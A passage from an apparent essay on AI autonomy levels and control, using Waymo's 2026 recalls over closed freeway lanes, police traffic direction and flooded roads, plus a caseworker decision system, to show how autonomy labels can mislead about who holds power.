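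The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country. The company filed another recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars, but was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared. Waymo also filed a recall for a fault in how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic, which it had already corrected with an update.

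Waymo can restrict where its cars go before it knows how to fix a fault. It also did this for flooded roads, after finding that on faster roads its cars might slow down for deep water without stopping, a defect it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April 2026, every affected car had tighter weather limits and new maps, while the permanent remedy was still under development (NHTSA, 2026).

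Waymo therefore has a mixed record on the four questions about designers. It set the aim of not holding up buses but didn't predict what that aim would lead to after the August release. It can change the software in every car within weeks, though the change may not achieve what it wants. It can also withdraw its cars from freeways, and it accepted the drawbacks of doing so three times in 2026. California can also keep the cars off freeways, so Waymo shares that power with the state.

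Waymo clearly has power over where and whether its cars drive. The cars' response to closed lanes is the best candidate for something it can't control, since incidents continued after the June update. But the evidence doesn't yet support attributing that power to the cars. Waymo is still trying to correct them, and eleven incidents in 40 days may be occasional errors rather than a consistent way of treating closed lanes. To tell the difference, we would need to know how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

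Waymo's control also depends on owning its cars. If it had sold them and the owners could refuse updates, its position would be closer to that of a developer whose model other people have downloaded. The cars could still be at level 4, and passengers might not notice a difference.

### Errors the cases reveal

Someone who relied on autonomy levels alone could misjudge these cases in several ways:

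- Using one number for a whole system. The exceptions-only arrangement averages 7.7, against a nominal 5 for approval, so it looks like the one with less human control. Yet the caseworker may change more decisions there. Likewise, "level 4" describes the Waymo car in Austin both when it stopped by itself and when it waited for an answer from Michigan.
- Comparing the agent with the wrong party. A passenger who can't touch the wheel might conclude that nobody controls the car. She would then have no explanation for why every Waymo car in the country stopped using freeways in the same month.
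- Trusting the label. "The caseworker approves every decision" is true of 900 files she hasn't read. "Advice" is a fair description of a remote worker's job, but it doesn't tell a rater whether the car will move without it. In both cases, the rater has to find out what would have happened if the person had answered differently or not at all.
- Treating lost user control as the agent's gain. If the city moves from approval to stop only, the caseworker loses her veto and the vendor's setting causes 100 extra refusals instead of 96. The vendor has gained power over those four applicants. It would also be a mistake to assume that designers always gain what users lose. Waymo's passengers have no say over which lane the car takes, and Waymo itself hasn't managed to keep its cars out of the closed ones except by taking them off the freeway.
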